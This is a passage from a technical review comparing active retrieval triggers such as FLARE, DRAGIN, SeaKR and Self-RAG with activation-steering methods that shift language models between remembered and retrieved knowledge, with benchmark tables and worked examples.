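The opposite error occurs when a model can reliably recall a fact but could word it in several ways. When stating that Tesla had cholera, it may divide its probability among "caught", "contracted" and "developed", so that none of them reaches 0.8 and the system searches unnecessarily. This is more likely in long sentences because one low-probability token is enough to trigger a search. If each token had an independent 5% chance of falling below the threshold because of its wording, a sentence of 20 tokens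 would trigger a search 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

### FLARE against a trained classifier

*Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how often active retrieval methods correctly decide whether to search. Its benchmark has four parts, each with 8,000 requests, half of which require a search. A request may require one because the user asks for it, the task needs facts, the answer changes over time or the model doesn't know the answer.

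UAR, an active retrieval system, reads the model's activations at the last token of the request and passes them to four small classifiers, one for each of the following checks. UAR searches if the user wants a search. Otherwise, it skips the search if the task needs no facts. If the task does need facts, it searches when the answer changes over time or the model seems unable to answer from memory. The language model itself stays unchanged.

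Guessing whether to retrieve would be right 50% of the time. With Llama2-7B-chat, FLARE was right 56.5% of the time and UAR 85.3%. With the 13B version, the figures were 57.2% and 86.3%.

The overall comparison is somewhat unfair to FLARE, because Jiang and colleagues designed it for long answers and not to notice when a user asks for a search. Cheng and colleagues mostly tested short answers. But FLARE did even worse on the part that tests its main purpose, recognising whether the model knows the answer. With the 7B model, it scored 53.6% against 72.3% for UAR, even though Cheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave FLARE its best results on the benchmark itself. That threshold was 0.006 for the 7B model, far below the 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues used on most of their datasets. Cheng and colleagues suspect that Llama2's chat models are poorly calibrated.

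UAR had an advantage because its training questions came largely from the same datasets as the test questions. Cheng and colleagues retrained SKR, an older method, on the same examples of known and unknown questions. SKR uses BERT, a small language model that has no access to Llama2's activations, yet it predicted with 70.3% accuracy whether Llama2-7B-chat knew the answer. Much of UAR's lead on this part therefore probably comes from its training examples, and only a little from reading the activations. The task is also hard, since training all of Llama2-7B-chat as a classifier raised accuracy only to 75.7%. The researchers counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly ten times out of ten, so some of the "unknown" questions must be ones that it usually gets right.

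### Triggers that use more than token probability

SeaKR (Yao and colleagues), DRAGIN (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2024) and Self-RAG (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) each replace FLARE's rule with a different trigger.

| System | It searches when | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| DRAGIN | a meaningful word is uncertain and later words depend on it | token probabilities and attention weights |
| SeaKR | repeated attempts at the next step leave the model in different internal states | activations from 20 sampled attempts |
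| Self-RAG | the model writes a special "retrieve" token, or gives it a high enough probability | a model trained to write such tokens |

DRAGIN scores each token t as

score(t) = H(t) × a(t) × s(t),

where H(t) is the entropy of the model's prediction (high when the probability is spread over many tokens), a(t) is the most attention that any later token pays to t, and s(t) is 0 for common words such as "the" and 1 for all others. If a score passes the threshold, the system cuts the text off at that token. It then searches with the earlier words to which the token attended most. This stops the system from searching over trivial words, but "caught" and "contracted" could still set it off.

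SeaKR handles differences in wording more directly by comparing the model's activations, which should be similar for two wordings of the same fact. It has the model attempt the next step 20 times and takes the middle-layer activation vector at the end of each attempt. It then computes the determinant of the matrix of dot products between every pair of vectors. For two vectors of length 1 with dot product c, the determinant is 1 − c² (leaving out a small correction), which is 0 if the vectors are identical and 1 if they are at right angles. A high determinant means that the attempts disagree, so the system searches. But if the model wrongly answers malaria all 20 times, the vectors will agree and SeaKR won't search. Like FLARE, it fails when the model's memory is firm but false.

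Self-RAG depends less on the model's confidence. Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether documents from the web would help with various requests. They used its answers to train a second model, which added "retrieve" tokens to a large set of training texts. The final model, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, learned from these texts to write the tokens itself. It can therefore learn to search for some kinds of request even when its confidence is high, but GPT-4's labels don't measure what this model remembers. In Cheng and colleagues' test, the 7B version judged correctly whether a task needed facts 72.8% of the time, but whether the model knew the answer only 56.0% of the time.

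Su and colleagues found that FLARE's main weakness is its timing. With Llama2-7B-chat, their version of FLARE scored lower than using no retrieval on all four datasets they tested. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, FLARE scored 14.9%, no retrieval 18.4%, and DRAGIN 23.2%. To isolate the effect of timing, they gave several methods the same rule for forming queries and tested them with Llama2-13B-chat on IIRC, whose questions need information from more than one page. The model answered 12.8% of questions correctly when it searched at the moments FLARE chose, 17.1% when it searched at every sentence, and 18.7% when it searched at the moments DRAGIN chose. In a separate test where all methods used DRAGIN's timing, FLARE's queries, which are based on the upcoming sentence, did better than those of the other older methods.

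DRAGIN did not perform best in every test, although its abstract claims superior performance on all tasks. In the paper's results, a single search at the start did better on IIRC with Llama2-13B-chat, and no retrieval did better on StrategyQA with the 7B model.

FLARE also looks better on simple questions. When Yao and colleagues allowed each retrieval method one search per question, Llama2-7B-chat answered 25.3% of Natural Questions correctly with FLARE, 25.6% with SeaKR and 13.4% without retrieval. On HotpotQA, with several searches allowed, SeaKR reached 27.9%. These are exact-match scores on a 2023 model, so the order of the methods matters more than the percentages.

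### Models trained to search

FLARE's variant with written search requests did poorly partly because Jiang and colleagues could only prompt the model, not train it. Later researchers have trained models to make such requests. In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, which strengthens the responses that earn a reward. The model reasons in writing, searches when its reasoning calls for it, reads the results and continues. The training included no worked examples of when to search. Chen and colleagues report that the benefits of training on one dataset carried over to other benchmarks. *Search-R1* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason and use a search engine.

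With this approach, a model can decide to search without using a probability threshold. It might search because a question is about recent events or because two results disagree, even if it would have answered with high confidence. It can also write "I don't know the year" and then look the year up, whereas FLARE would accept that sentence as finished. But the model can still skip a search when it is confident in a wrong answer.

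FLARE does not seem to have been tested directly against models trained in this way, so it is unclear whether triggers like FLARE's are still competitive. In older experiments, triggers newer than FLARE's beat its original form on most tests with the same Llama2 models. Triggers based on uncertainty still appear in recent work, however. *IntrAgent* (2026), which presents an AI agent for reviewing scientific literature, uses DRAGIN as its baseline for retrieval during generation. Such triggers also need no training, so they are easy to add to an open model.

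Methods like FLARE and SeaKR are harder to add to a closed model than to an open one. *Fast or Better?* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are impractical for many applications because they need access to a model's internal states. This objection applies more to SeaKR, which needs activations, than to FLARE, which needs only token probabilities and originally ran through OpenAI's public interface. The paper's own system uses the question to choose no search, one search or several before the model begins to answer. It combines two classifiers, one trained to use fewer searches and one trained for reliability, and the user sets the balance between them.

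### When the fetched passage contradicts memory

These triggers determine only whether the system retrieves evidence. The model may still ignore that evidence when it contradicts the model's memory. When FLARE has the model rewrite a sentence, it keeps the result without checking it again. The answer will therefore contain a false date if the model reads that Tesla returned in 1873 but still writes 1875. FLARE also keeps any error the model copies from an incorrect passage.

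FLARE can accept an error even after retrieving a passage that corrects it. Suppose the biography fetched for the date one step earlier also says that Tesla caught cholera. The model drafts its next sentence without that biography, so it may write "He caught malaria there" from memory. If "malaria" has a high probability, the system accepts the sentence.

Triggering retrieval on uncertainty also affects which conflicts arise between retrieved passages and the model's memory. The system mostly fetches passages about facts the model remembers weakly, and the model is probably most likely to follow passages in those cases. When the model is confident in a false answer, the system often never fetches the passage that would contradict it. A high rate of following documents under FLARE would therefore be weak evidence of how the model handles passages that contradict its confident answers.

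Better decisions about when to search may bring only small gains in accuracy. UAR beat FLARE by 29 points on Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, but when they tested Llama2-7B-chat on six ordinary datasets, average accuracy was 50.5% with UAR, 48.5% with FLARE and 49.2% when searching every time. The two gaps between UAR and FLARE aren't strictly comparable, because the six datasets differ from the benchmark. Yao and colleagues found that SeaKR gained more from its methods for choosing and combining evidence than from its trigger.

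Those methods could go wrong when retrieved evidence conflicts with the model's memory. SeaKR fetches three passages and keeps the one that leaves the model least uncertain. If one passage agrees with a false memory and another corrects it, SeaKR may well keep the first. Yao and colleagues didn't test this case.

Self-RAG checks how the model uses the passages it retrieves. It writes a candidate sentence for each passage and generates tokens that rate whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence and how useful the reply is. It then prefers the candidates with the best ratings. This could catch a sentence that ignores its passage, but the support rating only measures whether the sentence is faithful to the passage, so a sentence copied from a false passage can get the top rating. CtrlA tries to influence the model more directly by steering its activations, as well as deciding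 when to search.

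## How does activation steering shift a model between sources?

Activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model processes a prompt that contains a passage, without changing the weights or the prompt. In the Tesla example, it could make a model that was about to answer "malaria" answer "cholera" instead, or the reverse, depending on the vector's strength and sign.

### The recipe in two dimensions

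The usual recipe starts with two sets of prompts that make the model behave differently. A researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activations at one layer and token position, and averages them within each set. The steering vector is the difference:

v = mean activation on set A − mean activation on set B.

In later runs, the system replaces the activation h at that layer with

h' = h + αv,

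where α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards its behaviour on set A, and a negative α towards its behaviour on set B.

Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how this works. Suppose the first number supports the remembered answer, the second supports the passage's answer, and the later layers simply use them as the two logits. Set A contains questions without a passage, which produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), with a mean of (4, 2). Set B contains questions with contradicting passages, which produce (1, 3) and (1, 5), with a mean of (1, 4). The steering vector is then v = (4, 2) − (1, 4) = (3, −2). (All these values are invented.)

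Now the model reads the Tesla question with the biography, and its activation is h = (3, 2). Without steering, it answers malaria because 3 is greater than 2. The table shows how α changes the answer, assuming malaria and cholera are the only possible answers.

| α | h' | Logit of "malaria" | Logit of "cholera" | Probability of "cholera" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | (4.5, 1.0) | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3% |
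| 0 | (3.0, 2.0) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 27% |
| −0.2 | (2.4, 2.4) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 50% |
| −0.5 | (1.5, 3.0) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 82% |

The gap between the logits is 1 + 5α, so the answer switches at α = −0.2.

In a real model, the vector is an average over hundreds of questions with different answers, so anything specific to one answer, such as the word "cholera", mostly cancels out. The vector must instead carry something the questions share, such as a tendency to rely on the passage, which later layers then turn into a particular word. Those layers also respond nonlinearly. Adding a large enough multiple of the vector takes the activation far outside its normal range, and the model starts to write nonsense.

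### Questions with and without a passage

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, applied this recipe to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their set A contains questions alone, such as "What is the capital of France?" Their set B contains the same questions, each after a passage that contradicts the correct answer, such as "The capital of France is Lyon." To build the vector, they kept only questions where the model knew the fact well but still followed the passage. It had to answer correctly in the original wording and in four paraphrases without the passage, and give the passage's answer when it saw the passage.

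They chose the layer by comparing the two mean activations, a and b, at the last token of the prompt. For each layer they computed the cosine similarity,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. (In the two-dimensional example it is 0.65.) They steered at the layer with the lowest similarity, leaving out the final layer when its difference merely reflected the words the model was about to write. The choice was layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and 21 in Qwen3-8B. This avoids having to test every layer on questions. When the researchers ran that test anyway, layers with low similarity tended to steer best.

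The system adds the vector v only once, at the last token of the prompt. Since v points from the conflict prompts to the plain questions, a positive α shifts the model toward memory and a negative α shifts it toward the passage. The researchers chose α using separate validation questions.

The vectors were learned and tested on NQ-Swap and MacNoise, two sets of questions whose passages contain a replaced answer. The model could answer every test question correctly without a passage. The table shows the rates before and after steering towards the source named in each column.

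| Model | NQ-Swap: memory only | NQ-Swap: passage only | MacNoise: memory only | MacNoise: passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% | 46.1% → 57.5% | 27.3% → 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% | 50.8% → 54.5% | 22.2% → 35.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% | 45.5% → 76.9% | 25.4% → 40.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% | 50.3% → 61.6% | 23.8% → 31.1% |

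Steering worked in both directions in every model, but unevenly. On NQ-Swap, it moved Llama 23 points towards memory and only 6 towards the passage, but moved Qwen 8 points towards memory and 19 towards the passage. Lou and colleagues report a similar pattern of control in most of their tests on four larger models.

The columns count only replies that contain one of the two answers and not the other. Replies with both answers or neither count as failures, and they made up 16.9% of unsteered Llama's replies on NQ-Swap. Llama's 6-point gain towards the passage probably came at least partly from replies that had given only the memory answer, because the two rates generally moved in opposite directions as the researchers varied α. The gain alone doesn't establish this, since it could have come entirely from the failures.

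The "both" group also contains very different replies. Asked who sang "White Wedding" after reading a passage that credits Dido, a strongly steered model wrote that the context points to Dido "while the parametric answer is Billy Idol". That reply makes the conflict explicit and is arguably the best one available. Another reply in the group placed the wreck of the Titanic "in the Saint Petersburg in the North Atlantic Ocean".

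Lou and colleagues checked their string matching against a language model that judged 100 replies per dataset without seeing the original labels. The share of replies in each group never differed by more than 7 percentage points between the two methods, but they could still have labelled individual replies differently.

### Is the vector about conflict?

A prompt with a passage differs from a bare question in many ways besides containing a contradiction, such as being longer. The vector might therefore capture only the presence of a passage.

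As a control, Lou and colleagues built vectors from random splits of the data and applied them with the same α. With these vectors, Llama's rates on NQ-Swap were 32.2% for memory-only answers and 49.2% for passage-only answers, almost the same as without steering. This may be a weak test, because two random halves of a set have nearly the same mean. Unless the researchers lengthened it, the difference between those means would be a very short vector, which would have little effect whatever its direction.

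Two other controls are more informative. One used a vector built by contrasting bare questions with passages that supported the right answer, and the other used a vector built by contrasting them with irrelevant passages. On MacNoise, memory-only answers rose from 46.2% to 73.5% with the normal vector, to 67.1% with the vector from supporting passages and to 62.1% with the one from irrelevant passages. The paper doesn't explain why the 73.5% is much higher than the 57.5% in its main results, so these figures are best compared only with each other. Across four datasets, the vector from irrelevant passages produced about half to four-fifths of the normal vector's gain towards memory.

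Contradiction mattered more when the model was steered towards the passage. Passage-only answers on MacNoise rose from 27.4% to 44.5% with the normal vector, but only to 31.2% and 34.0% with the controls. On CounterFact, a set of altered facts, the normal vector made passage-only answers slightly more common, while both controls made them slightly rarer. The three vectors point in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90. Lou and colleagues conclude that their vector captures more than general sensitivity to context. That seems right, but much of the shift towards memory apparently comes from making the model act as if there were no passage.

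If the goal is to make a model answer from memory, deleting the passage would be simpler than steering. The models could answer all the test questions correctly without a passage, so deleting it would have produced the remembered answer nearly every time, whereas steering Llama produced it 56.8% of the time. Steering towards memory is worthwhile only when the passage has to stay in the prompt.

### Setting a knob to a fixed value

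*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who pastes in an opinion article and asks for its main argument, for which the model should rely on the article. When the user then asks for criticisms of the argument, the model still needs the article but also has to draw on its parametric memory.

Minder and colleagues looked for where a model makes this choice by giving it a false context, a question, and an instruction either to use only the context or to ignore it. They scored models by pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gives the context's answer under one instruction and the true answer under the other. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task and copied activations between runs that differed only in the instruction. Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough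 to switch the answer. The context's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, so the model seems to choose a source before it arrives at the answer. This fits the probing results on Llama3-8B, where the source the model would use was most predictable around layer 16 or 17.

Minder and colleagues didn't take a difference of means. They trained a vector u of length 1 at layer 16, adjusting it until swapping the activations' components along u between two runs with opposite instructions also swapped the answers. They then dropped the instruction from the prompt and set the component by hand:

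h' = h − (u · h)u + cu,

with c = 6 for the context and c = −6 for memory. The middle term removes whatever the activation had along u, and the last term puts in a fixed amount. Two activations with components of 1 and 5 would both end at 6, whereas adding 5 to each would take them to 6 and 10. Ordinary steering pushes a model further even if it is already using the desired source, and the knob avoids this.

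The fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83% with the knob and no instruction, compared with 95% with the instruction and no knob. The same vector gave 73% in the ordinary instruct model, which had never been trained on the task, well above that model's accuracy with written instructions. In the base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, accuracy with the knob was 0% unless the prompt also contained worked examples. Minder and colleagues found similar vectors in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

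This form of steering works best when the model can copy its answer straight from the context. It works less well when the context changes only one step of a calculation, such as the value of 5 + 1, and the model has to work out the rest.

### Editing separate features

A single activation mixes many kinds of information, so adding a vector to it may change things the researcher didn't mean to touch. SpARE, which Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025) present in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, tries to make narrower edits with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features from a long learned list:

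h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ + b.

Each fᵢ is the direction of one feature, zᵢ ≥ 0 is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant vector. "Sparse" means nearly all the z values are zero for any given activation. Ideally, each feature then stands for one identifiable thing.

SpARE learns only from prompts with a passage that contradicts the model's memory. It groups these prompts by whether the model followed the passage or its memory. Both groups contain passages, so the presence of a passage can't explain differences between them. SpARE then ranks the features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's value indicates about which source the model will use, and keeps the top ones. Some of these features have higher average values when the model follows the passage, and the rest when it follows its memory.

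To push a model towards memory, SpARE weakens the passage features and strengthens the memory features:

amount removed = min(current value, typical value)

amount added = max(typical value − current value, 0),

where the typical value is the feature's average in the group it belongs to. If a passage feature is at 2 and its typical value is 3, SpARE removes 2 and stops at zero. If a memory feature is at 1 and its typical value is 4, SpARE adds 3, but if it is already at 5, SpARE adds nothing. The size of the push therefore depends on the prompt. SpARE turns these amounts back into a vector, multiplies it by α and adds it to the original activation. Rebuilding the activation from the edited features instead brought accuracy close to zero, because the autoencoder's sum is only an approximation.

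Zhao and colleagues steered Llama3-8B by removing some features and adding others in four neighbouring middle layers. On NQ-Swap, steering towards memory raised the rate of remembered answers from 26.6% to 47.5%, and steering towards the passage raised the rate of answers from the passage from 42.7% to 77.7%. Both steps were necessary. When they only removed features, the model gave neither answer, and when they only added features, it did worse than with no steering.

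A version of SpARE that made the same edit for every prompt had almost no effect. This is surprising because Lou and colleagues' vector is also fixed, yet it has a large effect. How researchers build the vector seems to matter a great deal. An ordinary steering vector that Zhao and colleagues tested for comparison raised remembered answers in Gemma2-9B by about one point on NQ-Swap. Lou and colleagues' vector raised memory-only answers in the instruct version of that model by 48 points.

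SpARE also needs a sparse autoencoder for the model it steers. Public ones existed for Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, but Zhao and colleagues had to train their own for Llama2-7B.

### Steering only towards the passage

Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) designed ContextFocus only to make models follow their documents. They build the steering vector from two sets of prompts. The first contains only a question, and the second adds a passage and an instruction to answer from it, worded in 20 ways so that the vector doesn't depend on one phrasing. They subtract the mean activation for the first set from the mean for the second, so a positive strength favours the passage, the opposite of Lou and colleagues' convention. They also add the vector at every token the model generates.

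On NQ-Swap, Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer 55.5% of the time without steering, 67.0% with a vector built from passages alone, 64.0% with one built from the instruction alone, and 75.4% with one built from both. About 1,500 examples were enough to build the vector, and adding up to 12,000 more left it practically unchanged.

On the single-step questions in ConFiQA, steering with ContextFocus raised Llama-3.1-8B's context-following rate from 35.3% to 70.9%. Steering can correct outdated knowledge. When the prompt named Brian Niccol as the chief executive of Starbucks, unsteered Llama still answered Kevin Johnson, while steered Llama answered Niccol. But ConFiQA's passages are false, and some of the replies that steering changed were useful warnings. After reading that the United Kingdom uses the Swedish krona, the unsteered model replied that the currency is the pound, not the krona.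 The steered model followed the passage and stated as fact that the currency is the krona, without mentioning the pound or the conflict.

### How close are the designs?

Lou and colleagues tested their own versions of the rival methods on NQ-Swap. Each column gives the rate for the source they steered towards.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, memory | Llama-3.1-8B, passage | Qwen3-8B, memory | Qwen3-8B, passage |
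|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.7% | 49.4% | 46.5% | 36.7% |
| ContextFocus | 44.6% | 56.8% | 49.1% | 42.3% |
| Knob | 53.5% | 52.3% | 50.8% | 46.1% |
| SpARE | 58.7% | 52.7% | 49.2% | 54.4% |
| Lou and colleagues' vector | 56.8% | 55.5% | 54.6% | 56.0% |

No design performs best in every case. Lou and colleagues mark their 55.5% for steering Llama towards the passage as the best result, but ContextFocus did slightly better. So did CSKS (57.2%), a method from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*. Their method is more consistent across models than its rivals, which is probably its main advantage.

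The comparison may understate how well the competing methods work. SpARE gained 3 points towards the passage in this comparison but 35 in its own paper. Both results could be correct, since the two papers used different versions of Llama 3 and different scoring rules, but the gap suggests that a method's score depends a lot on who sets up the test.

Small choices within a method can matter as much as the choice of method. When Lou and colleagues added their vector between the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer instead of after both, Mistral gave the passage's answer 71.1% of the time, up from 60.2%. The same change cut Gemma's memory-only answers from 80.9% to 33.8%, which eliminated the effect of steering.

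### Steering against a better prompt

A developer who wants a model to follow its documents can also reword the prompt. Anand and colleagues tested an opinion-based prompt, which attributes the passage to someone called Bob and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". Their ordinary prompt already told the model to answer according to the context. The table shows context-following rates on ConFiQA, where the passages for multi-step questions contain either one false fact or several.

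| Model and questions | Ordinary prompt | Opinion prompt | ContextFocus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, single-step | 35.3% | 70.4% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multi-step, one false fact | 30.2% | 36.9% | 54.5% | 48.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multi-step, several | 12.5% | 30.0% | 53.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral-7B, single-step | 58.9% | 66.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |
| Mistral-7B, multi-step, one false fact | 29.3% | 42.0% | 40.5% | 51.4% |
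| Mistral-7B, multi-step, several | 19.7% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, single-step | 47.3% | 64.0% | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, multi-step, one false fact | 37.1% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, multi-step, several | 28.8% | 50.6% | 40.9% | 53.4% |

On single-step questions, the prompt did almost exactly as well as steering in all three models. On multi-step questions, steering was far better than the prompt in the smaller Llama but worse in Mistral and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Combining the two usually worked best, although in the smaller Llama, adding the prompt undid some of the gain from steering on multi-step questions.

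Another advantage of the opinion prompt is that a reply about Bob's opinion can be honest even if the passage is false, as can a reply that begins "according to the passage". The drawback is that the user gets an answer to a slightly different question.

Zhao and colleagues compared SpARE with a different kind of prompting, in which worked examples show the model which source to use. SpARE did better in every test, but often only slightly on NQ-Swap. There, it got Gemma2-9B to answer from memory 44.1% of the time, compared with 43.1% for the examples, a difference well within the variation between runs. On MacNoise, examples meant to make Llama3-8B follow the passage lowered the rate at which it did so from 69.4% to 51.8%, while SpARE raised it to 92.2%.

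### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding influences the choice of source without touching the activations. It computes each word's logit with and without the passage, and favours words that the passage made more likely. A simple way to write this is

adjusted logit = logit with passage + β × (logit with passage − logit without passage).

Suppose "malaria" has a logit of 3 with the biography and 5 without it, while "cholera" has a logit of 2 with it and −1 without it. Given the biography, the model would normally answer malaria. With β = 0.5, the adjusted logits are 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 for malaria and 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 for cholera, so the model answers cholera. A negative β shifts the logits towards memory.

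Of the steering papers discussed here, SpARE's contains the only direct comparison with this method. These are its exact-match scores on NQ-Swap.

| Method | Llama3-8B, memory | Llama3-8B, passage | Gemma2-9B, memory | Gemma2-9B, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 26.6% | 42.7% | 26.3% | 46.0% |
| Context-aware decoding | 33.7% | 65.7% | 41.2% | 63.1% |
| Worked examples | 43.7% | 73.4% | 43.1% | 70.2% |
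| SpARE | 47.5% | 77.7% | 44.1% | 73.8% |

Context-aware decoding was much better at making Llama3-8B use the passage than at making it use its memory, and SpARE outperformed it in both directions. Anand and colleagues tested a related method, COIECD, which is designed to intervene only when it detects a conflict. It hardly changed Llama-3.1-8B's rate on single-step ConFiQA questions (35.5%, compared with 35.3% without intervention).

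### Fluency and cost

Steering too strongly can damage a model's internal state, which prompting can't do. Anand and colleagues varied the strength of ContextFocus in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 single-step ConFiQA questions and counted the replies that immediately repeated words or short phrases.

| Steering strength | Passage's answer | Remembered answer | Replies with marked repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
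| 0 | 36.1% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 57.3% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 24.3% | 5.0% | 52.9% |

Beyond a strength of 2, the model gave the passage's answer less often, but it didn't return to the remembered answer and increasingly gave neither. In one reply at strength 3, it got stuck repeating "mother's mother's mother's", and in another it broke off after "Brian Nic". The repetition measure wouldn't detect the second failure, so it probably understates the damage. Anand and colleagues use a strength of 2 for every question, though they note that some questions would benefit from stronger steering.

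Steering takes little extra computation because it adds one vector during a normal pass through the model. Context-aware decoding needs an extra pass without the passage, and COIECD needs three passes in total. On ConFiQA, Llama-3.1-8B took 1.9 seconds per answer with no intervention, 5.0 with COIECD and 1.25 with ContextFocus. The steered model finished sooner because its answers were half as long, though its time per token rose slightly.

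Building the ContextFocus vector took about 13 minutes on one type of graphics processor, whereas training the model with ContextDPO, a method that rewards answers faithful to the passage, took more than five and a half hours. With the ordinary prompt, ContextFocus scored higher than the trained Llama-3.1-8B on two of the three kinds of question. With the opinion prompt, the trained model scored 4 to 11 points higher on all three. Training may therefore be worth the extra time for a developer who always wants the model to follow its documents, but a steering vector is easier to switch off when a document turns out to be wrong.

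## Is steering more accurate than active retrieval such as FLARE?

Nobody seems to have shown that steering alone gives more accurate answers than FLARE. The main direct comparison involves CtrlA, which searches during generation, as FLARE does, and also steers the model towards honesty. CtrlA outscored FLARE on all seven datasets in its developers' tests, but it kept most of that lead when they switched the steering off.

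The two techniques do different jobs. Active retrieval changes which text is in the prompt, and steering changes how the model processes whatever text is there. If neither the model's weights nor its prompt contains the year in which Tesla returned to Smiljan, a steering vector can't supply it. FLARE can fetch a biography that gives the year, but it can't make the model use it. For a question that turns on one fact,

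P(correct) = P(E) × P(correct | E) + P(no E) × P(correct | no E),

where E means that a passage with the answer is in the prompt. FLARE mainly tries to raise P(E), whereas steering changes how often the model is right with or without the passage.

To see how the two could add up, suppose the passage is in the prompt 60% of the time, and the model answers correctly 80% of the time with it and 20% without it. Overall accuracy is then 56%. Better searching that raises P(E) to 80% would bring accuracy to 68%. Steering that raises accuracy with the passage to 90% would bring it to 62%, and both together would bring it to 76%. (These numbers are invented.)

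### How CtrlA combines the two

The system in *CTRLA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses two vectors. It adds an honesty vector to the model's activations, but only reads a confidence vector to decide when to search.

To find the honesty vector, the researchers told Mistral-7B to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and followed this with a statement about science, which could be true or false. They then ran the same statement with "dishonest" in place of "honest". For each token of the statement and each layer, they computed

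difference = activation with "honest" − activation with "dishonest".

The statement is identical in both runs, so the difference must come from the instruction. CtrlA uses 1,024 examples to find the first principal component of the differences in each layer, the direction along which they vary most. While the model writes, CtrlA adds 0.3 times this vector to every token's activations in layers 5 to 18.

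None of these prompts contains a retrieved passage or a conflict, whereas the vectors of Lou and colleagues and ContextFocus come from contrasting prompts with and without passages. Steering towards "honest" may make a model more likely to answer "I don't know", but nothing in the way the vector is built favours documents over memory or the reverse.

The confidence vector comes from the same procedure, with "confident" and "unconfident" as the contrasting words and statements that GPT-4 wrote on 27 topics. For each token the model writes, CtrlA computes

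confidence = rescaled average of (activation · confidence vector) − τ,

where the average runs over layers 10 to 25, the rescaling takes account of the earlier tokens, and τ is a threshold, normally 0. A negative result means that the model is unconfident. CtrlA ignores common words and words that have already appeared in the question or the answer. If any other word in the draft sentence has a negative score, the system searches. This replaces FLARE's test of token probabilities.

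CtrlA can form the search query in two ways, both similar to FLARE's. The first deletes new words that the model was not confident about from the draft sentence and adds what remains to the user's question. The second has the model write a short query to check the draft. The model then writes the sentence again with the retrieved passages in the prompt and the steering still on.

Honesty steering made the model say "I don't know" more often, which created a problem for the retrieval trigger. Liu and colleagues found such replies hard to detect from confidence, because a model can give them with high confidence. They added a check, which FLARE lacks, that looks for refusal phrases and starts a search when it finds one. If the model instead replies that the retrieved passages are irrelevant, CtrlA rewrites the query and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

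### CtrlA's scores against FLARE's

The table gives the main results, in percent. "One search" means a single search before answering.

| Dataset | CtrlA's base model | No retrieval | One search | FLARE | CtrlA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 53.8 | 62.7 | 72.4 | 76.4 |
| PopQA, rare subjects | Mistral-7B | 25.7 | 51.9 | 48.3 | 61.8 |
| FreshQA, strict scoring | Mistral-7B | not reported | 33.0 | 39.8 | 43.8 |
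| ASQA | Mistral-7B | 18.8 | 32.4 | 29.9 | 37.0 |
| Biographies | Mistral-7B | 41.9 | 78.6 | 74.8 | 83.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Llama2-7B-chat | 14.6 | 16.9 | 14.3 | 34.3 |
| HotpotQA | Llama2-7B-chat | 18.4 | 16.4 | 14.9 | 32.3 |

TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and FreshQA includes questions whose answers change over time or that rest on a false premise. The ASQA score is the share of expected short answers that appear in the reply, and the biography score is the share of claims in a biography that a reference source supports.

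FLARE did worse than a single search on five of the seven datasets, and on the last two it also did worse than no retrieval. A lead over FLARE therefore overstates CtrlA's advantage over simpler systems. On PopQA, for example, CtrlA was 13.5 points ahead of FLARE but only 9.9 ahead of a single search. On ASQA, the leads were 7.1 and 4.6 points.

These low scores come from small models. When Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on a GPT-3.5 model, it easily beat retrieving only once on 2WikiMultihopQA, so FLARE's ranking may depend heavily on the model.

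Systems that don't use steering have also beaten FLARE. On 2WikiMultihopQA with Llama2-7B-chat, DRAGIN scored 22.0% and SeaKR 30.2%. SeaKR's lead over FLARE was about 16 points, compared with 20 for CtrlA.

### How much of the lead comes from steering?

Liu and colleagues ran CtrlA without honesty steering, and again with a written instruction to be honest instead of the steering vector. All CtrlA scores here are from Mistral-7B.

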